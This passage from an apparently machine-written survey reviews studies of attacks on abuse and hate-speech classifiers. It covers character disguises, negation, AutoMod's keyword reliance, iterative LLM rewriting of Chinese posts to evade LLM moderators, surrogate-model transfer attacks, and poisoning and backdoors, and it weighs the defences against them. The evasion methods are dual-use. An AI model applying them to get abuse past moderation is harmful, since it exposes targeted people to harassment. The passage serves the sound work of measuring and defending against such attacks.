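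Tests on one or two short phrases are also a poor guide to how attacks affect real comments. When Berezin and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on the Jigsaw data, 50 added words lowered its F1 score for toxic comments only from 0.80 to 0.79, but fifteen added sentences lowered it to 0.44. Adversarial training raised it to 0.82, but training against one attack did not protect well against the other. A model trained on comments with added sentences found 93% of the toxic comments with added words, but only 57% of the comments it flagged were toxic.

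### A "not" in front of the insult

Negation causes the opposite error, a false positive. "Sam, you are not a clown" is harmless, but a classifier that relies on the word "clown" flags it. This error harms people who defend someone or deny an accusation, rather than helping a harasser get an insult through.

Alexiou and Mertoguno tested whether Perspective still made this mistake. One of Hosseini's comments scored 0.952 originally and 0.80 with "not" before the insult. They then built two sets of 382 and 418 comments by inserting "not" before the words that raised Perspective's score most. Perspective correctly classified only 0.3% of these comments as harmless.

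That figure probably makes Perspective look worse than it is. Alexiou and Mertoguno acknowledge that some comments with several insults still had highly toxic words without a "not", and flagging those comments is correct.

Their proposed shield splits a comment into parts and has the classifier score each one. If a negated part scores above 0.5, the shield replaces its score s with 1 − s. It then averages the scores, weighting each part by its number of words. Suppose "Sam, you are" scores 0.05 and "not a clown" scores 0.90. Each part has three words, so the comment's score is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075.

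The shield recognised 82% of the comments in the smaller set as harmless and 87% in the larger one. A version that estimates the weights by querying Perspective repeatedly reached 84% and 86%. Replacing the negated words with their opposites worked on at most 42% of the comments, partly because many insults have no opposite.

Every comment in these sets counted as harmless, so a program that never flags anything would have scored 100%. Alexiou and Mertoguno do not report how often the shield lets real abuse through. The shield might also create a new way to evade the classifier. "Sam, you are not just a clown" is still an insult, but the shield would probably treat "not just a clown" as negated and lower the score to about 0.08.

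### Twitch's AutoMod

Streamers on the video platform Twitch can use AutoMod to hold back chat messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it in channels that only they could see, using four English datasets. At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets where the hate is mostly implicit, it caught only 6 to 7%.

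AutoMod seems to depend heavily on particular words. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and it then caught all 110. They also had GPT-4o disguise 50 sensitive words and phrases in six ways, including added punctuation, added spaces and phonetic spelling. AutoMod caught all 50 in their original form but as few as 4% after some of the changes. It still recognised nearly every disguised version of a few very common slurs, which suggests Twitch had prepared for those.

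Shukla and colleagues tested only fifty fragments and don't report checking whether people could still read the altered text. One of the six methods reverses the letters, turning "clown" into "nwolc", which many readers wouldn't recognize either.

The same dependence on words that means harassers can get past AutoMod by changing a few letters also causes it to block harmless messages. GPT-4o wrote sentences that used 20 sensitive terms in an educational or empowering way, which Twitch's own rules allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

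### Nine kinds of disguise

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on nine kinds of change to English comments from the Jigsaw data. They altered both harmless and toxic comments so that a detector could not succeed by treating every odd spelling as abuse. They tested each kind of change on 1,294 comments. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score about 50%.

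| Change | Illustration | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | ContiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra symbols | cl#own | 77.2% | 66.2% | 85.6% |
| Repeated letters | clooown | 64.6% | 52.2% | 87.2% |
| Swapped letters | clwon | 70.5% | 61.1% | 85.2% |
| Missing letters | clwn | 60.5% | 56.5% | 84.0% |
| Look-alike characters | cl0wn | 64.8% | 50.8% | 90.4% |
| Masked letters | cl\*\*n | 63.3% | 59.4% | 82.9% |
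| Abbreviations and slang | "LOL" for "laughing out loud" | 50.9% | 51.0% | 80.6% |
| Supposed expert's introduction | "I am a botanist." | 66.4% | 84.5% | 92.2% |
| Unrelated words in front | "Lamp, river." | 64.4% | 81.1% | 90.2% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 62.5% | 86.5% |

On unaltered text, the reported losses imply an accuracy of about 87% for Perspective and 84% for OpenAI's service. Perspective's model reads bytes, which should help it handle altered characters, and it did better than OpenAI's service on all six character changes. It did worse on added text, although Berezin and colleagues had found that friendly words barely changed its score. Kang and colleagues used many comments instead of one phrase and put the extra text in front, which may explain the difference.

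GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, was 85.8% accurate on the original comments and 69.5% accurate on the disguised ones. Low scores on these disguised comments do not represent accuracy on all disguised comments, because Kang and colleagues kept only those that had already fooled detectors such as Meta's Llama 3. GPT-4o-mini reached 80.1% on NoisyHate, a collection of disguises written by real users, which Kang and colleagues describe as milder than their own.

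ContiGuard itself is a BERT classifier that learns one kind of disguise after another. For each comment, GPT-4o-mini suggests what the text might mean and which clues point to abuse. The classifier turns both the comment and the suggestion into lists of numbers and mixes them:

f = (x + w · a) / (1 + w)

Here x represents the comment, a the suggestion, and w a weight that depends on how much the two differ. If w is 0.5 and one of the numbers is 0.2 in x and 0.8 in a, the mixture is (0.2 + 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.4. GPT-4o-mini can recognise "clown" in both "clwon" and "cl0wn", so the mixtures for the two spellings have something in common.

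ContiGuard also tries to suppress features that don't help to separate toxic from harmless comments. It looks for features that push the probabilities of both classes in the same direction. With only two classes, this cannot happen, because raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the program presumably uses the scores from which it calculates the probabilities instead. Leaving this step out lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 86.3%.

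The last component keeps a few examples of earlier disguises and trains the classifier to represent them as it did before, because a classifier that learns "cl0wn" may forget "clwon". Ordinary training on one kind of disguise after another ended at 78.3%.

ContiGuard had an advantage over the commercial services because it had trained on 2,584 examples of every disguise in the test. An ordinary BERT model trained on all nine kinds at once reached 85.9%, almost the same as ContiGuard, so most of the gain over Perspective probably comes from training on suitable examples. The continual method mainly spares the platform from retraining on everything whenever a new disguise appears.

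### Twelve rounds of rewriting

A fixed test shows how a classifier handles known disguises, but a harasser whose post is removed can try again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulated these repeated attempts against seven large language models acting as moderators. It started with 5,002 Chinese posts that real platforms had missed until users reported them. About a fifth were abusive, and the rest were pornography, spam, gambling and advertising.

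In Chinese, a writer can also hide a word by replacing a character with another that sounds the same, or by splitting a character into its parts. For instance, 好 ("good") becomes 女子, which normally means "woman". A reader can put the two halves back together, but the model receives different characters.

The researchers divided the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises. For each group, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote the posts according to a common strategy. The moderator then judged the new versions and gave its reasons. DeepSeek rated how much of the harmful meaning had survived, worked out what had gone wrong and proposed a new strategy. The program kept the new strategy only if it improved the average of

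b · c

over the group, where b is 1 if the post got past the moderator and 0 if not, and c is the rating for meaning, from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two prevents a rewrite from succeeding just because it has become harmless. After 12 rounds, a post counted as a success if it got through with a rating of at least 0.5.

| Moderator | All posts, missed as written | All posts, success after 12 rounds | Abusive posts, success after 12 rounds |
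|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

Abuse was harder to disguise than the other categories, but on average more than 60% of it still evaded detection. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. The 38.4% missed as written is not a normal error rate, because all of these posts had already evaded detection on a platform.

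Jian and colleagues call their success rates a conservative lower bound, but their check with human readers suggests that the true rate could easily be lower than reported. The readers confirmed that the harmful meaning had survived in 228 of 272 apparent successes, or 84%. They also found it in 128 of 166 posts that had got past the moderator but received a low rating. If these shares apply to the seven moderators, the reported success rate of 80.3% falls to about 67%. Adding the low-rated posts could raise this to at most about 82%, and only if the moderators had blocked nothing.

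The result also depends on which model rewrites the posts. Against Gemini, DeepSeek's rewrites succeeded on 48.3% of abusive posts, Qwen3-32B's on 24.0% and GPT-5.5's on 1.2%. In tests across all categories, GPT-5.5 mostly refused, returned a warning or wrote something harmless. A harasser would choose a model that complies, but would rarely face a moderator that explains each decision, as the moderators in this test did. The study covers only Chinese and did not measure how often the seven moderators flag harmless posts.

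### Undoing the changes and what it costs

Character normalisation converts a comment to a standard form before the classifier reads it. The program replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, removes symbols inside words and shortens repeated letters, so that "cl#0oown" becomes "clown". This works well when the altered word has only one sensible reading, but each rule also alters some harmless text. Shortening repeated letters turns "looser" into "loser". Removing spaces to find split-up insults turns "that wit" into "thatwit", which contains "twit".

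Look-alike letters from other scripts are particularly difficult to handle. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, looks exactly like the English "cop", so a program that converts every Cyrillic letter to its Latin look-alike would turn the Russian word into the English one. Converting only words that mix alphabets avoids this, but an attacker can evade that rule by writing "ape" entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

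Restoring masked letters can harm the people the classifier should protect. Someone who reports that a classmate "called me a cl\*\*n" may have used the asterisks to be polite. Once the program restores the word, a classifier that relies on keywords as heavily as AutoMod does would probably block the report.

Spelling correction replaces an unknown word with the most similar one in a dictionary. It works well for "clwon", but it treats everything outside the dictionary as a mistake, including names, slang and dialect. It could change Clowne, a town in Derbyshire, to "clown", and the Welsh word "twt", meaning neat, to "twit". Speakers of a dialect that the dictionary covers poorly would have more of their words replaced and run a higher risk of false positives. A corrector that considers the whole sentence should make fewer such mistakes, but takes longer. Neither method helps when an attacker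 adds friendly words after an insult.

A platform can also convert the comment to an image and read it with text-recognition software or an image network. This removes invisible characters and makes a Cyrillic "е" look the same as a Latin one. Misspellings remain, and software set up for English would read the Cyrillic word "сор" as "cop". Recognition also takes extra computation and may introduce errors, although plain text on a white background is much easier to read than a meme's caption.

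A platform can score both the original and the converted text and act on the higher score. This keeps it from missing insults that the conversion damages, but it can also increase false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments in each version, it will flag between 5% and 10% of them overall, depending on how many it flags in both. Sending a comment to a moderator when only the converted version scores high would limit the harm from false positives.

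Retraining avoids fixed rules but requires examples of disguised text. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a BERT model trained on one kind of disguise usually did poorly on the others, sometimes no better than guessing. Jian and colleagues found that fine-tuning three smaller language models on 5,000 real moderation cases gave little protection against repeated rewriting. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

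None of these studies measured how retraining affects the classification of dialect or slang. ContiGuard's accuracy of 86.5% reflects both missed abuse and harmless comments flagged by mistake, in a test where roughly half the comments were toxic. If the classifier got 13.5% of each kind wrong, and a platform received 10,000 disguised comments, 1,000 of them abusive, it would catch 865 abusive comments and wrongly flag 1,215 harmless ones. Most of the flagged comments would be harmless.

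## Transfer between models and the comparison of success rates

Attacks such as TextFooler and ToxicTrap need dozens or thousands of queries per message, far more than a platform with a hidden detector is likely to allow an ordinary user. Public scoring services also limit use. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen et al., 2026) reports that its experiments were limited to 60 requests a minute on Perspective and 10,000 tokens a minute on OpenAI's moderation service.

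A query limit can make a strong attack useless. In tests by Juarez and colleagues, the word attack on the GRU network succeeded on 88% of Instagram sessions but took an average of 2,568 queries per session, or 43 minutes at 60 queries a minute. Ranking the words by deletion takes about one query per word, and an average session has 590 words. If a platform allowed only 50 queries, the attacker would run out before ranking a tenth of the words or trying any synonyms. On Twitter, the same attack on a GRU needed an average of only 55 queries per tweet. Fifty would be enough for some tweets, but how many can't be determined from the average.

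The attacker can get around the limit by preparing the message on a surrogate model and sending only the finished version to the real detector.

### Training a copy of the detector

In *HateBench*, the attacker first sends many texts to the detector, records its outputs and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa surrogates on 80% of a collection of 7,282 machine-written texts, half of which were hateful. On the rest, the surrogates' outputs matched the detector's 93.3% to 95.5% of the time.

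The researchers then ran TextFooler on the surrogates with 120 hateful texts and submitted each result to the real detector once. The table compares this with running TextFooler directly on the detector. TweetHate is a freely available hate-speech classifier.

| Detector | Direct attack, success | Direct attack, queries per text | BERT surrogate, success | RoBERTa surrogate, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
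| Perspective | 96.6% | 329 | 37.8% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 97.4% | 222 | 25.4% | 32.7% |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 207 | 20.8% | 49.6% |

The altered texts fooled the surrogates at least 95.6% of the time, so more than half of the attacks worked on a surrogate but failed against the real detector. One likely reason is that TextFooler stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes. In the earlier example, "Sam, you are a complete jester" scored 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5. A slightly stricter detector might give it 0.55 and reject it. The attacker could keep replacing words until the surrogate's score was 0.30, but each further swap might weaken the insult.

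The search also looks for the surrogate's mistakes, which the detector may not share, so agreement on ordinary texts predicts transfer poorly. The two surrogates for TweetHate agreed with it almost equally often (93.3% and 95.5%), yet the attack succeeded more than twice as often with RoBERTa as with BERT.

*HateBench* counts one query per text for the surrogate attack, excluding the 5,800 needed to train the surrogate. With these included, attacking 120 texts takes about 5,950 queries, compared with about 39,500 for the direct attack on Perspective. The surrogate attack takes fewer queries in total once there are at least 18 texts. If the service allowed 50 queries per text, an attacker with 120 texts could send 6,000, just enough to train the surrogate and try every text once. An attacker with a single insult would have to use a much smaller training set. With only 100 training texts, the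 attack on TweetHate still succeeded 23.3% of the time.

On a platform without a scoring service, the attacker would have to publish the training texts to learn the detector's outputs. Half of those texts are hateful, so the platform would probably suspend the account soon. The method is more realistic if the platform uses a detector that anyone can query elsewhere. *HateBench* recommends that operators watch for many similar requests, especially while an attacker is collecting outputs to train a surrogate. Requests made for a surrogate may be harder to spot than a direct attack, which sends hundreds of versions of the same insult.

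Becker and colleagues repeated the study and found that surrogate attacks still transferred, including when they trained the surrogates on texts from a partly different set of language models. OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its moderation model, and direct attacks on the new one succeeded about 5 percentage points less often. But even the weakest attack, which only misspells words, succeeded 71.1% of the time.

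They also found a flaw in the original test. *HateBench* had chosen texts that scored above 0.055 on OpenAI's service but counted any text below 0.37 as harmless, so six of the 120 texts counted as harmless before any change. The published success rates for that service match multiples of 1/114 after rounding, which suggests that the original researchers left these six out. Other texts just above 0.37 would still have been easy targets. On a new random sample, success rates for OpenAI's service and TweetHate were 6.2 points lower on average.

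### What models have in common

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compares 63 networks trained on the same news articles or film reviews. Changing "keep" to "preserve" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" in one article about tax cuts made all 63 networks misclassify it. "Chairman" probably occurs mostly in the business articles of that collection, so every network, whatever its design, learned to associate the word with business.

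Abuse classifiers also learn to rely on similar words. *HateBench* lists the 15 most influential words for each of its three detectors, and "weak", "confused" and "lack" are on all three lists. If two detectors rely on "clown", replacing it lowers the score on both. Poisoning can also transfer, as Enneifer and colleagues found with misogynistic comments.

Differences between models reduce transfer. Yuan and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting values, and then varied one feature at a time. When an attack on news articles replaced words with synonyms one after another, changing how the text was split into tokens lowered the transfer rate by 28.6 points. Changing the architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, changing the word vectors by 8.5 and changing the number of layers by 6.6. With a genetic search instead,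 none of these changes lowered the rate by more than 5 points on either dataset. Tokenization still mattered most, but the size of the effect appears to depend on the attack.

A different tokenizer alone doesn't protect a detector from a transferred attack. The attack prepared on BERT, which reads word fragments, still got 37.8% of the texts past Perspective, whose model reads bytes.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In the news experiment, attacks prepared on LSTM networks fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, but attacks prepared on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-family models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect. Even between two BERT-family models, an average of 39.6% of attacks transferred.

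An attacker can make an attack more likely to transfer by preparing the message on several different surrogates and averaging their outputs. A replacement that exploits a peculiarity of one model then has less influence on the result. Yuan and colleagues found that such attacks transferred much better than those prepared on a single model. According to *SEP-Attack* (2026), the few existing transfer methods for text all use several surrogates, and the two earlier ones it discusses had low success rates.

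### TextFooler's early transfer results

In 2019, Jin and colleagues tested transfer: they took texts that had fooled one model and ran two other models on them. The table shows error rates calculated from the accuracies they reported for those two models. The last row gives each model's error rate on unaltered IMDb film reviews.

| Attack prepared on | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
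| Convolutional network | – | 15.1% | 9.8% |
| LSTM | 25.1% | – | 12.1% |
| BERT | 15.9% | 14.9% | – |
| No attack | 10.8% | 10.2% | 9.1% |

BERT misclassified 9.8% of the reviews altered to fool the convolutional network, hardly more than the 9.1% it got wrong without an attack. The comparison is rough, because reviews that the convolutional network originally classified correctly are probably easier than average. Still, most of these transfer rates clearly consist largely of errors that the second model would make without an attack.

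In Jin and colleagues' results on film reviews, attacks prepared on the LSTM caused more errors on average than those prepared on BERT. This contradicts their claim that attacks prepared on BERT, the more accurate model, transfer better.

Transfer was higher, between 32.3% and 50.6%, on a task where the model judges whether one short sentence follows from another. These rates include some cases where the alteration changed the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a sentence about a running child. "A girl is running" doesn't, so a second model that changes its answer is correct. When human readers checked this task, the labels for original and altered sentences agreed in only 85% of cases.

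### Swapping words without asking the detector

In *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, Emmery and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker even less information. Their method neither queries the target classifier nor copies it. They call the changes "model-agnostic" and use them without first checking whether they fool any classifier.

The target was a BERT classifier trained on 4,789 bullying and 72,243 non-bullying messages from Ask.fm, MySpace, YouTube and Twitter. A separate naive Bayes classifier, trained on Formspring posts, determined which words to replace, though one table caption lists it as a support vector machine. As in TextFooler, the attack ranked words by how much deleting each one changed this second classifier's output, and it usually selected one to three per message. A language model then suggested replacements, which gave up to five altered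 versions of each message.

Depending on the language model, the target's F1 score on the bullying samples fell from 0.614 to between 0.436 and 0.520. Its recall fell from 53.7% to between 36.2% and 44.4%, so it missed roughly a sixth to a third of the bullying it had caught before. The larger losses came partly from choosing words with a BERT model trained on the Jigsaw comments rather than with naive Bayes, which lowered recall by another 5 to 6 points.

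Some of the altered messages may no longer have been bullying. Emmery and colleagues used only automatic scores to check whether the messages kept their meaning, and they concede that antonyms do about as well as good synonyms on one of these scores. In one of their examples, "I don't get why people like u" became "I don't get why you love u". The study shows that the classifier is sensitive to vocabulary, but the share of real bullying that would go undetected is therefore probably smaller than the fall in recall suggests.

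The researchers then added altered messages to the training data, which raised the number of bullying examples to 28,148. Training on replacements suggested by an ordinary BERT model raised recall on messages altered by other methods from about 40% to 56%, slightly above the original level for unaltered messages. In exchange, F1 on ordinary messages fell from 0.563 to 0.538. (This baseline is lower than the 0.614 above, probably because the test sets contain different proportions of bullying.)

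HateBERT's suggestions gave a better trade-off. F1 on ordinary messages stayed almost the same, at 0.562, and recall on messages altered by other methods rose by an average of 13 points. This average comes from the individual results. The paper's summary row gives 11 points, but two of its columns appear to be swapped.

### Pictures prepared on another network

For images, transfer depends on whether the two networks respond to the same pixels in the same direction. In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.002 or −0.002, changing every value by 0.01 lowered the total by 3.0, from 1.8 to −1.2. If the attacker calculates the change on a surrogate whose weights have the same sign as the target's for only 60% of the values, the other 40% of the changes raise the target's total. The total then falls by only 20% of 3.0, or 0.6, to 1.2. This gives a score of about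 0.77, so the target still flags the picture.

If the signs agree for 80% of the values, the total falls by 1.8 and just reaches the threshold. An attacker with the weaker surrogate could also reach it by tripling the change to about 8 brightness levels, which people are more likely to notice.

*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which transfer became much weaker when the surrogate differed from the target in its data source, architecture or balance of classes. An outsider's surrogate is likely to differ in all three. For example, research collections often contain about as many abusive images as harmless ones, whereas most images on a platform are harmless. *Old Tricks, New Models* tested deployed moderation services with simple edits, which need no surrogate, instead of calculated changes.

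Evtimov and colleagues reached a 45% success rate on memes, but the attacker and the target used the same public object detector, so this rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would transfer to a platform's private model.

### The attacks side by side

The table collects the main results. The success column gives attack success rates unless the entry says otherwise.

| Attack and study | Target and data | What the attacker knows or controls | Poisoned share or size of change | Queries per item | Success | Did people confirm the meaning? |
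|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter backdoor, Li and colleagues | BERT, toxic comments | Training texts and labels | 3% of the balanced training set; 1–5 characters | None | 69–99% | No; letters look alike |
| Meme Trojan, Wang and colleagues | Six meme detectors, text read by software | Training memes and labels | 1% of the training set; two dots | None | 48–97% | No; caption wording unchanged |
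| FGSM, Qu and colleagues | Five conventional image classifiers | Parameters | At most 0.01 per pixel value | None | 29–90% | No; change hard to see |
| PGD, Qu and colleagues | The same five | Parameters | At most 0.01 per pixel value | None | 99.8–100% | No; change hard to see |
| DeepFool, Qu and colleagues | The same five | Parameters | At most 0.01 per pixel value | None | 58–95% | No; change hard to see |
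| Word attack, Juarez and colleagues | GRU, Instagram sessions | Scores | Synonyms | 2,568 | 88% | No |
| Word attack, Juarez and colleagues | GRU, tweets | Scores | Synonyms | 55 | 87% | No |
| Word attack, Juarez and colleagues | CyberBERT, Instagram sessions | Scores | Synonyms | 1,750 | 12% | No |
| ToxicTrap, Bespalov and colleagues | DistilBERT, Jigsaw comments | Scores | Synonyms and character edits | 48–49 | 99% | No |
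| TextBugger, *HateBench* | Perspective, machine-written hate speech | Scores | 18% of words | 194 | 85% | 85% still equally hateful |
| TextFooler, *HateBench* | Perspective, the same texts | Scores | 12% of words | 329 | 97% | 73% still equally hateful |
| TextFooler on a RoBERTa surrogate, *HateBench* | Perspective, the same texts | Answers to about 5,800 training texts | 19% of words | 1, plus training | 47% | No |
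| Word swaps, Emmery and colleagues | BERT, cyberbullying messages | Nothing about the target | 1–3 words | None | Recall falls from 54% to 36–44% | Automatic scores only |
| Repeated rewriting, Jian and colleagues | Seven large language models, abusive Chinese posts | Verdicts and reasons | Whole post rewritten | 12 rounds | 63% | 84% confirmed across all categories |

The backdoor figures apply to an attacker who can plant false labels, while the PGD figures apply to one with access to the model's parameters, so comparing them does not show which attack is easier for an outsider.

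Studies differ in which inputs they count when calculating success rates. Bespalov and colleagues count only toxic comments that the classifier had caught, while Juarez and colleagues and Qu and colleagues include harmless inputs that the attack made the classifier flag. This can greatly change a result. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, an attack with access to BERT's parameters succeeded on 5,026 of 7,400 Jigsaw comments (67.9%), but only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic. At least 4,443 of the successes (88%) therefore made harmless comments look toxic, which would not help anyone get an insult past the classifier.

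Success rates can rank attacks in the wrong order if they do not account for whether the altered text keeps its meaning. *HateBench* also tested a version of TextFooler that does not change words for identity groups. Against Perspective, this restricted version succeeded 85.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the ordinary version. But 95.4% of the restricted version's successful texts were still equally hateful, compared with 73.3% of the ordinary version's. Multiplying the rates gives about 81% for the restricted version and 71% for the ordinary one, so the attack with the lower published success rate probably gets more hate speech past the detector. The annotators judged only small samples, but the restricted version also has the higher combined rate on the other two detectors.

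The surrogate attack has no such check, and it changed 19% of the words, compared with 12% for the direct attack. Its 47% success rate may therefore need a larger correction than the direct attack's 97%.

Success rates also depend on the threshold and the date of the test. *HateBench* counted a success against Perspective only when the score fell below 0.356. A website that rejects comments above 0.8, the default in Coral's plugin, would have let many of the texts through with fewer changes. Results on live services go out of date. Hosseini and colleagues evaded Perspective with altered comments in 2017, but those comments received high toxicity scores when *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) rescored them.

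Comparisons within one study are safer. Juarez and colleagues ran the same attack on the GRU and CyberBERT, so the gap between 88% and 12% on Instagram reflects the classifiers, although CyberBERT's limit of 30 tokens may account for part of it. *HateBench* used the same texts and the same detector for its direct and surrogate attacks. Its two TextFooler rows give the best available estimate of how many successes an outsider loses by relying on transfer, which is about half for Perspective.
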